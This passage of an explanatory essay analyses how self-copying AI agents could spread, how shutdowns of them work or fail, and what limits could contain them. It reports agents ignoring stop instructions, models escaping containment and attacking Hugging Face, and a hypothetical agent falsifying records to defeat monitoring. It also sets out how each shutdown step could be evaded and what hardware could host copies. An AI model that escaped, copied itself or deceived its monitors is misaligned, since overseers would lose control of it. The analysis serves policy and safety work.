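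These calculations assume that suitable machines never run out. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* includes a simulation in which an infection with a reproduction number of 1.5 spreads among 50 people and stops only because many later transmissions reach people who have already had it. A program that doubled each generation and could use each machine only once would exhaust a million machines by the nineteenth generation. Owners also reduce the supply when they repair machines after cleaning them, so a real population of copies might never recover after 99% were removed.

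They also treat average outcomes as certain. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability that an outbreak with $R$ above 1 dies out by chance as $1/R^n$, where $n$ is the number of initial cases. At $R=2$ this is 50% for one copy but only about 0.1% for ten, so chance extinction helps mainly at the beginning. An average below 1 can also be misleading. *A beta-Poisson model for infectious disease transmission* notes that some diseases with low averages still produce superspreading events, in which one case infects many people. If 99 of 100 copies made no others and one made 90, $R$ would be 0.9, and a defender who had seen only the 99 would badly underestimate the danger.

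A further assumption is that $R$ stays the same as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine what happens if agents work together and become better at adding new members as their number increases. In their model, $p(N)$ is the probability that $N$ agents succeed in a joint attempt. Success adds an average of $\kappa$ new agents per existing agent, while a share $\mu$ of the population disappears during each attempt. The reproduction number is therefore

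$$R(N)=\frac{\kappa\,p(N)}{\mu}$$

and the population grows only if $p(N)$ is above $\mu/\kappa$. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even, so $R$ is 0.5 and the group shrinks. Each doubling of the population reduces the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%. This seems a negligible gain, but it is enough to bring a group of about 463 agents to the break-even point, and larger groups grow.

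Crawley and Tanaka compare this with the strong Allee effect in ecology, where an animal population that depends on cooperation dies out if it becomes too small. The effect could also help defenders. Removing 99% of 10,000 such agents would leave 100, which is below the threshold, so the survivors would decline instead of recovering.

The figures are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a way of thinking about AI populations, not as a forecast. It assumes that resources never run out and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. The second assumption is doubtful for AI models, because copying them involves large transfers of data. But the model does reveal a gap in current testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on security-related tasks cover teams of at most 16. Agents have also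 cooperated in practice, using an internal message board during the July incident to share what they had found.

### What happened to earlier worms and botnets

The best evidence on how removal works in practice comes from ordinary malicious software. Some of these programs are worms, and others create botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that an operator controls. "Containment" in the table means the first measure that stopped the spread or cut off the operators. Most of these measures left some machines infected.

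| Program | Machines affected | Time to containment | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | About 6,000 | A few days | No known infections |
| Sality (2003) | Up to 1 million at its peak | 23 years | Over 15,000 infected machines when authorities cut it off |
| Conficker (2008) | Over 7 million in late 2009 | A few months | Nearly 1 million infected machines six years later |
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 at its peak | Over a year, until its creators pleaded guilty | Variants still in use in 2026 |
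| WannaCry (2017) | Over 200,000 | Less than a day | Signals from hundreds of thousands of internet addresses 18 months later |
| Kimwolf (2025) | Over 2 million | About six months | A new version active in August 2026 |

Only the Morris worm seems to have disappeared completely. It affected about a tenth of the internet, which then had only about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research centres with staff who could deal with it.

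The WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations on 12 May 2017. It stopped spreading the same day because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, activated a switch in its code without knowing what it would do. Such luck is a poor basis for planning. The switch also did not remove existing copies, so somebody had to keep it working to keep them inactive.

Defenders took control of the Conficker worm's command system in 2009, and the worm's creators abandoned it. More than seven million systems were still infected that October, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of material on the response. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the takeover. If the two counts are comparable, the number of infections took roughly two years to halve, even with nobody directing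 the worm.

National campaigns in Australia, Germany and Ireland had tried to speed up the clean-up. The Register (2015) quotes Asghari and colleagues as finding "no evidence for the impact of the leading remediation efforts". About 284,000 of the infected systems were also infected by another botnet, which the authorities had already broken up. Their owners had probably stopped looking after them or had never known that anything was wrong.

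Sality lasted much longer. Authorities in the United States and three European countries cut it off on 31 August 2026, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Police forces had been cooperating against it since 2017. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the technical work, called it the most complex botnet takeover it had ever attempted. The infected computers could no longer receive orders, but they remained infected. Investigators still had to identify the owners, who typically didn't know about the infection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, and the operator remains free.

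Yet Sality's history is also evidence against the most alarming reading of the reproduction number, because it shows that a program can decline even when it is almost impossible to eradicate. By the end, Sality was on about 1.5% as many machines as at its peak. At $R=2$, a remnant of that size would have regained its former numbers in about six generations, but Sality never did. People had probably replaced or repaired many of the computers it could infect.

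With Mirai and Kimwolf, the harder problem was that people could rebuild the program. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2017, but almost nine years later, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) still linked Mirai variants to infected devices.

The Kimwolf botnet was just forming in September 2025, according to CyberScoop. By March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities acted against it and three related botnets, the four had more than three million devices between them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian police arrested the alleged operator that May, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site. A new version of Kimwolf, active since February, survived both the March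 action and the arrest, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. It isn't clear whether the same people run it.

These numbers are less exact than they look, because researchers often count internet addresses instead of machines, and one machine can use several addresses over time. The Register reports that 12 million addresses sent signals from Conficker in six weeks, when only about a million machines were infected. Investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality over its lifetime, but it never controlled more than about a million machines at once. A defender who mistakes addresses for machines will misjudge both the size of the problem and the success of the clean-up.

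### How far the comparison holds

The history supports the claim that once a program runs on many machines, no single act removes every copy. Even the successful operations usually left some copies in place, but they prevented most of the harm by halting the spread or cutting the copies off from the people giving them orders.

Cutting off communication might not be enough to stop an AI agent. An ordinary bot has a fixed set of functions and waits for instructions, so it does little once defenders cut it off. A copy of a capable model carries the ability to plan in its weights. If it already had a goal, it could keep pursuing that goal without contacting anyone, and defenders would have to stop each of 15,000 isolated copies separately. An agent might also adapt when defenders found a weakness, whereas WannaCry's code contained the same switch until someone wrote a new version.

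A large model's size gives defenders a strong advantage. Worms and viruses usually take up a few megabytes or less, and a 5,000-gigabyte model would be about a million times the size of a 5-megabyte worm. A worm that small can run unnoticed on an old office computer, but the owner of the chips running the model would have good reason to check what was using them.

A worm can also infect almost anyone's computer, while relatively few companies own the hardware to run a leading model. Finding the model's copies would be more like checking a list of data centres than tracing a million neglected computers. Those companies would still have to cooperate, and switching off the wrong thing might hurt their customers. But the copies wouldn't have Conficker's main advantage, which was the enormous number of infected machines whose owners weren't paying attention.

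### Host devices and reachable devices

Whether an AI model could spread like a worm therefore depends heavily on how many machines could run it. The market research firm IoT Analytics estimated that about 21 billion devices such as cameras, meters and appliances were connected at the end of 2025, not counting ordinary computers and phones. This is an upper limit on how many of these devices an outside system could reach, since many have protections it might never get through. A very cautious lower limit is the three million devices in Kimwolf and related botnets, which criminals are known to have controlled. Most were video recorders, webcams, routers and similar equipment, and few if any could run a large model alone.

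Host devices are much scarcer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that needs 5,000 gigabytes would occupy 63 of them. With memory in the same proportion, the world's AI chips could hold roughly 240,000 copies if they did nothing else. The total has grown since then, but it remains tiny compared with 21 billion. Companies already use most of these chips, so a copy would have to displace somebody's work.

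The smaller a model is, the more machines can hold it. DeepSeek-R1, a freely available Chinese model from 2025, takes up about 400 gigabytes in one common form, which is too much for a typical laptop but manageable for a single powerful server. The 26-billion-weight Google model that Anthropic tested needs about 26 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of such machines. Microsoft has reported more than a billion active Windows devices, and if one in ten had enough memory (an invented share), over 100 million Windows devices alone could hold the model.

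Several devices can also host one copy together. Anthropic needed 15 television boxes to run the Google model, so two million similar boxes, about as many devices as Kimwolf had, could in principle run about 130,000 copies. But the boxes running each copy would have to stay connected to one another, and a household that unplugged one might stop the whole group. Counting every reachable box as a potential host would therefore exaggerate the threat, though the boxes do add to it.

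The effect on the reproduction number can be large. As an invented example, suppose each copy gains control of 100 random devices before someone removes it, and sets up a new copy on every one that can run the model. If one device in 1,000 can run it, $R$ is 0.1 and the outbreak is certain to end, after about 1.1 copies on average. If a smaller model raises the share to one in 50, $R$ is 2 and growth is likely, with the number of copies doubling each generation on average, even though the system is no better at taking over devices.

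For now, the models that fit on ordinary computers are not capable enough to complete the whole copying sequence. But as models that fit into 26 gigabytes improve, computers already in homes and offices become possible hosts.

Reachable devices would matter even if no model could ever run on them. A model in one data centre could direct millions of hijacked cameras, much as a botnet's operator does. Stopping the model would end its commands to the cameras, but an attack already under way might continue, and someone else could take control of them. After stopping every copy of the model, its operator would still have to deal with the fourth level of "off".

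## Who could order a shutdown, how fast it would work and what it would cost

In early 2026 an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents act as intended. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it continued despite her repeated instructions to stop. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), she had to do "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug".

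Yue had the technical means to stop the agent, because it ran where she could reach it. She had the authority, because the agent and the emails were hers. She was also willing, since she would have lost more emails by waiting and very little by stopping it. With a large AI system, different people may have the means, the authority and the willingness. A technician may be able to cut the power to a data centre but have no right to do it. A government may have the right but not know which data centre to contact. A company with both may still hesitate, because its customers would lose a service they rely on.

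### The six-step ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which Brown University published in October, examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped the control of the company running it. It arranges the possible responses in escalating steps. The last, cutting the electricity, is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
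|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud provider | The system has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
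| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and data-centre companies | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

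In a civilizational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues are more interested in a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false records so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The developer can't step in because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

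They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough in such a case. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. Even a lawful power cut might achieve little, because data centres have backup generators and batteries. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

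American judges sometimes issue emergency orders within hours, but they can act that fast only if somebody can already say which building and company the order should name and what law allows it. Colgan and colleagues found all three uncertain. They also found that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

The six steps may provide less safety than their number suggests. The paper gives four reasons why the earlier steps might all fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own logins and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. If these were independent and each had a 10% chance (an invented figure), all four would occur together in only one case in 10,000. But a capable system working against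 its operators could cause several at once. If it falsified records, for example, it would disable the monitoring and leave people with no grounds for agreeing that anything was wrong. The steps are therefore much more dependable in an accident than against a system that is trying to defeat them.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that couldn't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They say that cutting power is unlikely to work if a system can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The condition for success can be written as

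$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{move}}$$

where each $t$ is the time that one stage takes. Suppose that detection takes 2 hours, the order takes 24, and cutting both the grid and backup power takes 10, for a total of 36 hours (all invented). The four and a half days that a 5,000-gigabyte model needs at 100 megabits per second would leave enough time for the order. Over a connection 100 times faster, which is ordinary for a data centre, the transfer would take about 67 minutes.

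The model would still need one of the few machines large enough to run it. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, but the copying experiments have not shown this.

### What developers can do now

A developer that runs its own model can shut it down without a court order. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models it uses in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It tracks the research jobs that run a model, including training, testing and data processing.

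凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. Whenever a job requests more output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses if someone has cancelled it. It also refuses if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is a sensible design for a kill switch, because if the switch fails, the models stop rather than keep running with no way to shut them down.

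Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. The services that customers use have separate arrangements for taking a model offline, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to copies on other people's machines, whether a thief took the weights or OpenAI released them, as it did with its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already started.

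The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives much longer targets for the earlier stages. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

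A case that used all of this time would take an hour to reach a decision, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. OpenAI wants to make the halt itself immediate, but that would save almost no time in such a case. Letting the monitoring program pause a job by itself would save far more. The Chinese report says the program can now do this when the risk is high enough.

An incident on 20 September 2026 showed that a shutdown can fail even when detection works. A research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.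 Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI had the authority to stop its own job and evidently wanted to, so the weak point was the shutdown mechanism.

Shutting down an AI system is usually easy on a small scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told the journalist Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He thought local measures could have been enough for every incident up to September 2026, but said a worldwide shutdown would be "almost impossible".

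In a paper for RAND, Vermeer explored three ways to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue system down. The pulse would damage electronics over a huge area, including equipment that hospitals and water companies need. Shutting down the internet would cut off copies of the AI from one another and from their targets, much as a botnet takedown does, but each copy could keep running where it was. The hunting programs would have to run on many machines belonging to other people, and somebody would need a reliable way to stop them too. Such serious drawbacks strengthen the case for acting while a system still runs in a few known places.

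### Who would have the legal power

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security a specific power to order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials. The bill would also require the companies it covers to keep the ability to stop their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

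Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. They could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

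The bill would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test, and one of the models was unreleased. The revenue condition may also exclude some dangerous systems. A freely available model might earn its developer nothing, and a new model would have no earnings from the previous year unless regulators treated it as a new version of an old product.

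The more a system earned, the less the fines would deter the company running it. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so a company that kept it running and paid a fine of $20 million a day would lose heavily. A system that earned $36.5 billion a year (an invented figure) would bring in $100 million a day, and the company could pay the fine out of revenue. It would still face lawsuits and public anger, which might matter more to it than the fine.

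Despite these gaps, the bill would settle who has the authority to order a shutdown, and it would require developers to maintain the means for step 3 of the ladder. It wouldn't help much with the example in the Brown paper, where the developer has no control over the adapted agent.

On 30 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the new Congress, because Democrats will have the House majority and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post in the chamber. The British government rejected an AI kill switch in September 2026.

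Some critics think a kill switch would itself be dangerous, a view taken in the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The concern is reasonable because a criminal or a hostile state could misuse any control that turns off a service on which hospitals and airports depend. It applies only partly to the American bill. Developers can already stop the models they run, and under the bill an official would order a company to use its own controls but would not hold a separate switch. The concern applies more to proposals for building a switch into every chip.

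### What a shutdown would cost

No government has shut down an AI service that millions of people depend on, so the best evidence about the harm a shutdown would cause comes from accidents with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations.

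CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and restoring 99% of the affected systems took about ten days. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. That is about $635 for every machine that crashed. If the estimate is right, the true average must be higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and most of the rest of the world.

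An AI shutdown could cost less than the CrowdStrike outage, because switching off a model doesn't crash the computers that use it, and the official who ordered the shutdown could warn hospitals first. But it could also cost more. CrowdStrike's engineers knew what was wrong and could safely restart the machines once they had fixed it, whereas after a loss of control it might take weeks to learn whether the AI system was safe to turn on again.

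A simple calculation shows how dependence on a system delays the decision to stop it. Let $p$ be the probability that the system will do serious harm unless someone stops it, $H$ the harm that stopping it now would prevent, and $C$ the cost of stopping it. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

$$p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If $H$ is $100 billion (an invented figure) and $C$ is $5.4 billion, as in the CrowdStrike outage, officials should act once they think the harm is more than 5.4% likely. If the economy came to depend on the system so heavily that stopping it cost ten times as much, they would wait until the harm was more than 54% likely.

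Suppose also that the evidence builds up gradually, so that $p$ is 1% on the first day and doubles every day. It passes 5.4% on the fourth day (at 8%) and 54% on the seventh (at 64%). Dependence therefore delays the decision by three days, even though everyone judges the evidence honestly. If the system were spreading and its copies doubled daily, there would be eight times as many to find after the delay. Officials who understood this would act before $p$ reached the formula's threshold, because the formula leaves out the harm from waiting.

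A company has a further reason to wait, because it bears much of the cost of a shutdown while other people suffer most of the harm from leaving the system running. If it bore the full $5.4 billion cost but expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its threshold for a shutdown would again be 54%. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build, because a company that shuts down a system loses business and falls behind its competitors.

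Sourbut's point that dependence makes a system hard to stop therefore applies long before people lose the technical ability to stop it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, added that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Nobody faced this difficulty in the CrowdStrike outage because nobody had to choose whether to cause it.

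### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped valuable work for safety, which is evidence that companies will sometimes accept the loss. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its leading models in research jobs that could execute code or use internet tools. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the newest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

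OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. A competitor could hope to gain from the delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, although the following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to do so.

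The second pause followed the incident of 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models until it strengthened its systems. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot and planned a new run instead. TechSpot reports that work on the other models would resume only after the company had confirmed that its fixes worked and tested its defences further.

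OpenAI made these real sacrifices in a very competitive industry without being ordered to. They are weaker evidence about a shutdown that would hurt the public, because a company that will give up two weeks of research might still hesitate to cut off a hospital. Both pauses affected research and unreleased models, so customers kept the services they were already using. OpenAI could also choose what to stop and when to start again. The first pause began only after Hugging Face had fended off the attack, and Kahn points out that the second escape showed that the improvements made after July were insufficient.

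### Making shutdown more dependable

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are combining defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and cut off the computing resources they need. OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Automatic procedures would save the half hour that staff may now spend checking an alert, but they would also act on false alarms. If a monitor checked 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly stopped one in every 1,000 (invented figures), it would interrupt ten harmless jobs daily. Interrupting a training job would do little harm, because a laboratory can restart it. Interrupting jobs that run hospital equipment would do much more, and a company might then weaken the monitor to avoid complaints.

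Nitzberg suggests changing data-centre chips so that each one stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could then shut a system down by no longer sending the messages, which would work even if the machine had been cut off or its owner refused to cooperate.

Such a design would make every chip depend on the signal. If the signal were available 99.99% of the time, the chips would still stop for about 53 minutes a year, possibly all at once. Whoever controlled the signal could also halt much of the world's computing. The millions of AI chips already in use don't have the feature, so it would become effective only as companies replaced them. It wouldn't stop small models from running on home computers, but it could still be useful for the largest models, which can't easily run outside data centres.

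Developers can make existing switches more reliable by testing them often, though it takes many tests to justify much confidence. A switch that fails one time in ten would still pass 30 independent drills in a row about 4% of the time. Developers would need about 300 drills without a failure to be similarly confident that a switch fails less than one time in 100. Drills mostly reveal ordinary faults, such as the one that seems to have occurred in September. They are weaker evidence of how the switch would perform against a system trying to disable it, unless testers play the part of that system.

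Other preparations are institutional. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is useless unless a company has decided in advance how it will respond when something goes wrong. Governments need to plan ahead too, and the Brown ladder shows what they would have to settle. Officials could establish which court would hear an emergency request, whether an order would cover a data centre's backup generators, and which network companies serve each large facility. They could also require operators to keep a record of who is running what. None of this needs new technology, and much of it would help in other emergencies, such as a cyberattack launched from a rented server.

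Preparation can also limit the damage if shutdown fails. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control only at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. For the second kind, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI system could attack. Water companies, for instance, could keep their pumps off the internet so that a system nobody could switch off would be unable to reach them.

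Resilience would also make a shutdown easier to order. If hospitals and airlines could work for a week without an AI service, stopping it would cost far less. In the earlier example, cutting the cost from $54 billion to $5.4 billion would move the decision from the seventh day to the fourth. But spare capacity is expensive, and many organizations adopt AI to save on the staff who could take over from it.

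## Whether to restrict such a system, and by how much

Even a well-prepared shutdown begins only after somebody notices a problem. Step 6 of the argument is that people should limit the system's freedom before they start it. That freedom can include access to networks and tools, computing power, running time, the choice of goals, and the right to change or copy itself. People can limit any of these without limiting the others, and how much usefulness they lose depends on the task.

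### Designing a drug under tighter and tighter limits

Suppose a company asks a system to design a drug that blocks an enzyme a parasite needs to survive. At first the company sets no limits. The system can read new research online, order test compounds from outside laboratories, rent computers and work without a time limit. It can also switch to another disease, retrain itself on its results and start copies of itself to help. The company then adds one limit at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

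| Limit added | What the system can no longer do | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| No changing or copying itself | Retrain on new results or start helpers | Time, because improvements wait for engineers |
| Fixed goal | Switch to another enzyme or disease | Discoveries outside the brief, unless people follow them up |
| No live network access | Read the latest papers or place orders | Recent research, and time while staff check each order |
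| Capped computing power | Examine as many molecules | Possibly the best candidate |
| Fixed running time | Carry on a long search without a break | Time spent saving work and restarting |
| Answers only | Plan and run the project | Most of the saving in chemists' time |
| No output at all | Anything useful | The drug |

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, point out that the most secure method may make an AI useless, which defeats the purpose of building it. The drawbacks of milder limits vary greatly. Suppose the project needs ten rounds of laboratory tests lasting 21 days each, and the limit on network access means staff must spend two days checking the order for each round (all the figures in this example are invented). The checks add 20 days to 210, or about 10%. If the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a 20-day delay would mean about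 55 more deaths.

The cost of a cap on computing power rises less evenly. If one molecule in a million would work, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ molecules is

$$P=1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{n}$$

A system that can examine 10 million molecules will almost certainly succeed. With half the computing power, its chance of success is still above 99%, but with a tenth it is 63%, and with a hundredth it is below 10%. The company could halve the computing power with almost no effect on that chance, but a much tighter cap would probably ruin the project.

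The ban on copying would barely hinder this project, and it is the restriction most directly related to shutdown. But it is hard to enforce without other restrictions, because a system that can reach and control other machines may be able to copy itself anyway. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Here, the company would first remove the freedoms that the drug project doesn't need, and only then discuss the ones whose loss would hinder it.

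For those, it can compare the cost of a limit with the harm the limit prevents. If the 20-day delay cost $20 million and the possible harm were $100 billion, checking the orders would have to lower the chance of that harm by more than 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting the patients' lives would raise this threshold.

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and will continue to do so until its safeguards improve, even though live access helps models learn to browse.

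### Why the limits come first

If the program in Wiener's bottle factory had been unable to run the machines once the warehouse was full, the owner would have lost much less, even without learning anything about the market. Unlike an off switch, a limit set in advance can work before anyone notices that something is wrong.

It is also easier to loosen a limit than to impose one later. If the company starts the drug system without network access and it proves harmless, the company has lost some weeks. If the system starts with full access and proves harmful, it may already have copies of itself that a new limit wouldn't affect.

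Waiting until release to restrict a model would be too late, because it can do harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability, whatever the company's plans for release.

MrLight is right that starting cautiously has a drawback, because people have to let a program develop to see whether it develops in the right way. A system that has never had network access gives little evidence of how it would behave online. The company could restore one freedom at a time, for example by letting the drug system read a live database for a month before it may place orders. Good behaviour during that month would be some evidence, but not conclusive, since models can sometimes detect when people are testing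 them.

### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. An oracle for drug design, for example, would name a promising molecule, and chemists would decide whether to make it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined whether an oracle would be safer than an AI that is free to act.

In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argued that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about which values make a free agent safe, but they could all accept that an oracle is safe if it stays confined and answers accurately. This description of safety is also much shorter than a full account of any group's values. Armstrong used the length of a description as a rough measure of difficulty,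 much as Solomonoff used the length of a program to weigh explanations.

Armstrong's argument works best for narrow factual questions, such as "Which of these molecules binds most tightly to the enzyme?", where everyone can agree on what would make an answer correct. But the answer to "Which drug should we develop?" depends on side effects, price and the needs of different patients. An oracle that answered it well would need some of the values that he hoped to leave out.

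Armstrong didn't think oracles were particularly safe. An oracle could manipulate the people who question it, and a society could come to depend on one so heavily that nobody dared to turn it off. He still favoured them over free agents, because even an imperfect precaution can remove many of the ways a system might do harm.

An oracle that only returns text can't set up copies of itself, but people can still copy it. Anyone with the weights could also turn it into an agent, like the model that books a trip, so limiting it to text stops being a protection if somebody who wants an agent gets the weights. Many customers want one, since they would otherwise have to carry out every step themselves.

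### Runs that end automatically

In a 2020 reply to MrLight, who had asked how anyone would know when to pull the plug, a reader suggested limiting the running time instead. The reader advised always setting a time for the program to switch off before starting it, and deciding after each run whether to start it again. Nobody would then have to recognize the moment of danger, and the system would stay off if the programmer couldn't make sense of the results or wasn't there.

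A run has to be shorter than the time the system would need to do serious harm. A daily stop would interrupt a very large model copying itself over a slow connection, but would come far too late if the model had a fast data-centre connection. In that case, the company would have to use much shorter runs or also limit network access.

Shorter runs slow the work down. If saving the work, reviewing it and restarting takes an hour, the drug project loses 4% of its time with 24-hour runs and half with one-hour runs. The review may also become a formality, because a team that has restarted the system 200 times without trouble may stop reading the results. And as with the lamp shop, ending a run doesn't stop what the system has already started.

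*Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes limiting the choice of goals instead, by making shutdown the goal.

*Shutdown-Seeking AI* argues that shutdown is easy to describe and achieve, unlike the goals people really want an AI to have. An agent that seeks shutdown has no need to gather power first. Its designers would make it useful by letting it reach shutdown only after it had done something for them, such as delivering the drug design. This reverses the incentive of Omohundro's chess robot, but the agent might find that frightening people gets it switched off sooner than designing a drug would.

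### Whether a program can check another for harm

People would need fewer limits if they could check a program for harm before running it. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no checking program can do this correctly for every program. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. The sequence that defeats any predictor is built in a similar way.

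Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, $\text{Harm}(R,D)$, which always finished and correctly reported whether program $R$ would harm people when given input $D$. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$.
2. It then does something harmful.

Running $T$ harms nobody, because $T$ only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. The harmful action takes place only if $T$ finishes. Therefore

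$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I))=\text{true}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T\text{ halts on }I$$

The harm checker would thus solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

For example, suppose $T$ looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To decide whether the combined program is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. A perfect checker would also have to settle every other question that someone could put in this form.

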